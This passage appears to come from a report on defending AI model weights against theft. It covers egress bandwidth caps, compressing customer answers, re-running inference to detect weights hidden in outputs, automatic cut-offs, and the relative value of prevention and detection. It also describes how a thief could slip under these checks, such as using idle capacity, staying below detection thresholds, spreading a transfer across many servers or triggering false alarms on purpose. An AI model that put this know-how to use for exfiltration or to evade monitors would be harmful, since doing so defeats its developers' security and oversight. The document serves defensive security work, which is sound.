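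A thief who used all of the capacity would leave no room for customers, and the company would soon notice from their complaints. Using a tenth of it would be less obvious but would take ten days. However, the cap also has to allow for busy periods. If the busiest hours need twice the average, the cap has to allow 2 terabytes a day, and on average half of that is idle. A thief who used only the idle half could still finish in a day without slowing down any customers.

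Spreading the customers over ten data centres, each with its own cap, would make the theft take ten times as long if the thief had broken into only one of them. It would not slow a thief who controlled all ten and took a different part of the model from each.

A busy service could not meet the limit RAND suggests for SL4, which would restrict all outgoing data to a small share of the model's size, such as 5% a year. For a one-terabyte model that is about 137 megabytes a day, and the company in this example sends more than 7,000 times as much. RAND says more research is needed to set the figure, and its experts disagreed fiercely about the idea. Some called output limits incredibly useful and thought companies could adopt them without much harm to legitimate work. Others thought the limits would do severe harm and wouldn't stop a thief.

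RAND warns that a cap may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous, because a cap high enough for normal business might then let a whole model through.

Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" with the launch of Claude Opus 4. Its security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests someone may be copying the weights. Anthropic's longer report on the measures, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), lists the controls alongside a rule that two people must authorise sensitive access. The measures protect against non-state attackers. Anthropic hoped eventually to set the bandwidth limits so low that a thief would struggle to copy the weights unnoticed, even after taking over much of the company's network.

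### Compressing what customers receive

A company could lower its cap without turning customers away if it sent the same answers in less data. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tested several ways to do this in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026). Two of the researchers work for Anthropic.

The simplest method compresses the model's answers without losing any information. The company puts a small model that it doesn't mind losing on both sides of the cap. The small model predicts each token of the answer, and the sender transmits only enough information to correct the predictions, so predictable tokens take up very little space. On real chatbot conversations, this reduced the text to 18% of its size, counting each token as about two bytes. Versions of the small model trained on particular subjects, such as programming or fiction, reduced it to 9%.

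The large model can also rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before sending it to the customer. On competition mathematics problems, this brought the size down to between 3% and 4%. The researchers found little loss of accuracy when they picked the most compressible answers, but they did not measure whether the answers were as clear or as helpful.

Their most extreme method works like the game Twenty Questions. Anthropic's small model Haiku tries to solve a problem, then generates ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. The larger model Opus answers them, and Haiku tries again. Opus can reproduce Haiku's questions independently, so only the ten answers have to be sent under the cap, at one bit each. Together they are between 0.06% and 0.4% of the size of a full response from Opus.

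The table shows what each method could do for a company that sends a terabyte of text a day, if the method worked equally well on all that text. The last column assumes that the thief first shrinks the weights 32-fold, as in the earlier example.

| What the company sends | Lowest possible daily cap | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy the weights after 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 1 terabyte | 1 day | 45 minutes |
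| Text compressed without loss (9%) | 90 gigabytes | 11 days | 8 hours |
| Short rewrites (about 3.4%) | 34 gigabytes | 29 days | 22 hours |
| Ten yes-or-no answers (about 0.1%) | 1 gigabyte | Nearly 3 years | 31 days |

The method in the last row is far from practical use. A customer who paid for Opus would often get answers closer to Haiku's. Asking Opus questions let Haiku solve between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had failed and Opus could solve, depending on the test, and the 72% comes from only 12 problems. On most of the tests, Haiku did nearly as well, or better, when it answered its own questions, so much of the improvement came from checking its own work. Opus could also look up the correct answer before replying to Haiku, which it couldn't do for a real customer.

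Rinberg and colleagues suggest using the stricter methods only for the most capable models, and falling back on lossless compression when the questions fail. Lossless compression is the most useful result for now because the customer receives exactly what the model wrote. It still needs work, because both copies of the small model have to make identical predictions, and tiny rounding differences between chips can garble the rest of a message.

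### Checking answers for hidden data

A thief who controls the servers that answer customers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers for an accomplice to collect. A cap alone doesn't distinguish these answers from genuine ones. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check for such hidden data.

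A language model's random choices between likely tokens come from a starting number called a seed, so anyone with the model, the question and the seed can repeat the run and should get nearly the same answer. The company records every question, answer and seed. A separate, isolated server then picks some records at random and repeats those runs with a trusted copy of the model. If someone has altered an answer to carry other information, some of its tokens won't match the repeated run.

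Even honest answers don't always match, because chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run. In the experiments, these differences allowed more than one honest choice for only about 2% of tokens. The checking server estimates how likely it is that rounding caused each mismatch, and flags the mismatch if that likelihood is too low.

Checking an answer also takes less chip time than writing it. A model writes an answer one token at a time, but the server can check all the tokens of a finished answer in one pass, which uses the chips several times more efficiently. The server needs to check only a sample of the answers, as long as the thief can't predict which ones.

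The researchers tested the method on four models with between 3 billion and 30 billion weights, using 500 questions from real conversations. For the largest model, they calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the text's capacity for hidden data without being flagged. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. By then, open-weight models might have nearly caught up with the stolen one.

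The 0.5% is a ceiling, reached only if the thief makes perfect use of every token the checker would accept, and Rinberg and colleagues expect real thieves to do much worse. But the 200 days applies only if the thief needs the full terabyte. At 0.5% of a terabyte, or 5 gigabytes, a day, a thief could take a copy shrunk 32-fold in about six days.

The method works only if the checking server and the records are themselves secure and the thief has no other way to get data out of the network. It would not detect an engineer carrying the weights out on a drive. It detects hidden data but does not stop it unless the company holds back each answer until the server has checked it.

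False alarms may be a larger problem than the paper suggests. It gives the false alarm rate as under 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. If these rates apply to single tokens, as the design implies, then about one in 20 honest answers of 500 tokens would contain a flagged token at a rate of 0.01%, and nearly all would at 1%. The company therefore has to look for patterns across many answers, and the researchers don't say how.

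### Automatic cut-offs and human response

A security team can stop a theft that takes weeks, but one that takes minutes will be over before the team can respond. In the earlier example, a thief with a 10-gigabit connection copied a terabyte in 13 minutes, while the company needed an hour to respond. If an automatic system had cut the connection ten seconds after the copying started, the thief would have gotten only 12.5 gigabytes, or 1.25% of the model.

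The system has to monitor the total amount of data leaving all servers as well as the amount leaving each one. Rinberg and colleagues imagine a thief who controls 10,000 servers and sends one ten-thousandth of the model from each. For a one-terabyte model, each server would send only 100 megabytes, which might not be noticed.

An automatic system will sometimes cut off honest users because it has to act on the traffic alone, whereas a person can call the engineer who seems to be moving the files and ask why. As an invented example, suppose a company checks each of 100 connections every minute, which makes about 53 million checks a year. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the system will wrongly cut a connection about once a week. If one in 100,000 does, this will happen more than once a day. If each mistake costs $20,000 in lost service, the yearly cost is about $1 million in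 the first case and $10 million in the second. A detector that seems almost perfect can therefore still be too unreliable to control a busy connection.

Frequent false alarms can also make the company less safe. Managers who lose customers to them will want to make the system less sensitive or turn it off. An attacker could set off false alarms deliberately, to disrupt the service or to make staff stop taking alarms seriously.

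The company could instead have the system slow a suspicious connection and let a person decide whether to cut it. Customers would have slow service instead of none. In the earlier example, slowing the connection to 100 megabits a second would give the security team its hour to investigate, unless the thief had compressed the files 32-fold. With that much compression, the system would have to slow the connection to below about 70 megabits a second.

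The right choice also depends on who uses the connection. Cutting off a research server at night might inconvenience a few engineers, who can restart their work in the morning, but cutting off a data centre that serves customers could interrupt thousands of businesses. A company could therefore cut research connections automatically and slow the others. RAND is stricter at SL5, where the company must follow its security rules even if doing so takes the service down.

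### What prevention and late detection save

A company with a limited security budget has to divide it between preventing theft and discovering it afterwards. In an example with invented numbers, a theft would cause a loss of 100 units and has a 20% chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is 20 units a year.

Suppose better access rules and an egress limit would halve the chance of a theft:

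yearly saving from prevention = 100 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 10

Alternatively, the company could buy a detector that notices 90% of thefts after they have happened. If each discovery lets the company recover 5% of the loss, for example by warning others, then:

yearly saving from late detection = 100 × 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.9

Prevention saves about eleven times as much as the 90% detector. Even a perfect detector would save only 1, because the company can do so little after it discovers a theft. For the 90% detector to match prevention, the company would have to recover about 56% of each loss it detects. A bank that can freeze a stolen payment might recover that much, but it is hard to see how a developer could once its weights have been copied.

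The comparison leaves out what the two defences cost. If prevention costs 8 a year and the detector costs 0.1, prevention still saves the company more after costs, 2 a year compared with 0.8. But the detector saves 9 for each unit spent on it, compared with 1.25 for prevention, so a company that could afford only a little security would do better to buy the detector first. On these figures, prevention wouldn't be worth buying if it cost more than 10 a year.

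Strict limits also have costs that don't appear in a security budget. If a company's research is worth 200 a year and new access rules slow it by 5%, the company loses 10, which cancels out everything the rules save. Thiergart said that the strict separation of information common in secret American government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" to AI companies. Thiergart was also unsure whether a company could keep serving customers at SL5. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would most harm productivity and collaboration. Part of the slowdown may be temporary, since researchers can get used to new tools, but a company in a close race may not want to wait.

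Prevention can also fail without anyone noticing. An engineer might raise the cap for a large transfer and forget to lower it, or the cap might not cover an old copy of the weights that everyone has forgotten. If the cap was off for half the year, it would have saved the company only half as much. At SL4, RAND recommends continually testing the defences, both with software that tries to send itself out of the protected system and with staff who look for new ways to get data out. The company could also discover that the cap had failed by reviewing old traffic records, even if no thief had exploited the failure.

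The example also covers only one model. Suppose an intruder who goes unnoticed will also steal the next model, which is worth another 100. Halving the chance of a break-in then saves 20 a year, and the detector saves 18.9 if it finds the intruder before the next model is finished.

A company can use both defences, and they need many of the same records. An egress limit requires the company to know what data normally leaves and why, and investigators need the same information after a theft. Anthropic found that introducing its limits forced it to understand how data left its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. The records that Rinberg and colleagues would use to look for hidden data can also reveal ordinary faults in the service.

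If the company in the example has already halved the chance of a theft, adding the detector saves another 0.45 a year when only one model is at stake. That would hardly justify a new monitoring system, but it could justify having someone review records the company already keeps.
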